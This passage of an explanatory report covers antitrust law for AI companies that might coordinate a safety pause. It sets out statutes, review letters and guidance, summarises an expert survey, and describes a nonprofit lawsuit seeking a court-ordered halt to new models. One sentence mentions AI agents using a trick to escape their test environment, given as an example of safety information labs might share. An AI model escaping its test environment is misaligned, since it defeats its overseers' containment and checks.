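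Ferguson is concerned about regulation that burdens newcomers combined with an exemption that lets incumbents cooperate. His concern applies less well to a private halt, which would leave newcomers free to catch up. President Trump opposes regulation for nearly the opposite reason. He asked why AI executives would want rules that could drive their companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

The companies' request may also have grown. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let companies discuss a dangerous discovery but not jointly stop training because of it.

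Congress looked unreceptive to an exemption in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, but they may still not trust the companies to regulate one another.

### Why only a statute would stop the subscribers

Officials and lawyers have discussed three kinds of legal comfort, and a laboratory that confused them could make an expensive mistake.

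| Instrument | What it contains | Effect on federal enforcers | Effect on a private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress exempts certain conduct or changes the legal test | Binding | Binding on the judge, who must reject any claim the exemption covers |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge one proposed plan | The department can change its mind, and the FTC and the states are not bound | None directly, though a judge may find the reasoning persuasive |
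| Policy statement | The agencies explain how they will treat a general type of conduct | It guides their decisions until they withdraw it | None directly, though a judge may find the reasoning persuasive |

The Clayton Act gives injured people their own right to sue, which an agency has no power to waive even if it decides not to bring its own case. A friendly meeting with Woodward would therefore not affect *Buist*.

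Congress can take away the right to sue, even during a lawsuit. In 2002 young doctors sued over the national system that matches medical graduates with hospital training posts, claiming that it held down their pay. Two years later Congress declared that operating or joining such a programme does not violate the antitrust laws, and applied the rule to pending cases. The judge dismissed the suit. But the law left hospitals liable if they agreed on what to pay. A statute for AI could similarly protect joint safety tests while leaving an agreed halt to training open to antitrust suits.

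The closest model for agency guidance is the April 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the FTC and the Justice Department, to which Woodward alluded. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack, were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. They did not extend that assurance to exchanges about prices, output or business plans. A laboratory that warned its rivals of a trick AI agents use to escape their test environment would be sharing very similar technical information, but if it added that it would postpone its next model by six weeks, it would also be sharing a business plan.

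Mondaq therefore doubts that the 2014 statement settles anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases. It also cites the FTC's January 2025 statement on workers who organize, in which the agency interpreted an exemption that Congress had already written. No such exemption exists for AI, and an agency cannot create one by issuing guidance.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In September 2026, the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, and antitrust specialists were still asking for it in mid-November.

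A business review letter would suit laboratories with a definite plan, because they would have to tell the Justice Department who would pause, what would trigger the pause and how it would end. If the department refused to approve the plan, the laboratories would have a written warning. Approval would cover only the plan they had described.

None of this would protect them in Europe. Even the European Commission's guidance letters do not bind national courts, where customers can also sue for damages. An American letter would not bind the British Competition and Markets Authority.

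### What the specialists would prefer

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rival AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published their answers, without naming them, in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026). The experts could answer that existing law is adequate, or that an exemption or guidance is needed, and many took a position in between.

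Respondents most often opposed an exemption but favored some guidance. One wanted prompt business review letters, partly to reassure companies and partly to set limits, and warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought review letters suited the problem well but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

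Some respondents wanted no special treatment. One conceded that legal uncertainty may discourage useful cooperation, but thought a standards organization could handle safety within existing law. Another argued that the major developers had shown that their incentives do not protect the public, and that regulation in advance would work better than cooperation. At least one would have accepted an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing that informal tolerance would lead to more of it.

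The respondent who gave the most searching answer wrote that if agencies let companies suppress competition as far as safety requires, they would be accepting harm to competition in exchange for a different kind of benefit. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids that trade-off, and agencies have no expertise in making it. Other industries would soon ask for the same treatment for their own social goals. The respondent still favoured guidance, because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But guidance consistent with these objections could explain only how to cooperate without suppressing competition, which is of little use to companies planning a halt.

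The Chamber chose its contributors, so their arguments are more informative than the balance of opinion among them. The question also combined slowing development with coordinating releases. A respondent who thought existing law was adequate might have expected a court either to uphold the agreement or to strike it down.

Hanley and Rao, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, are less patient with the companies than most of the Chamber's experts. They propose a structure for safety talks to serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". But in practice their position is close to that of the Chamber's middle group, since both would allow discussions within limits and refuse the exemption.

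### Sued for not stopping

Eight weeks after the subscribers sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to order the halt that the subscribers fear. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they filed suit on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. They sued under California's unfair competition law, which despite its name covers many kinds of unlawful business practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

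The two suits are legally compatible because the subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down, while the nonprofits want a court to order a halt. If a judge imposed one after a contested trial, each company would be obeying the order and would not need an agreement with the others. A settlement would be riskier for the companies. If all five negotiated it together and promised the nonprofits the same six-month stop, the subscribers could argue that the companies had agreed with each other to slow down during the settlement talks.
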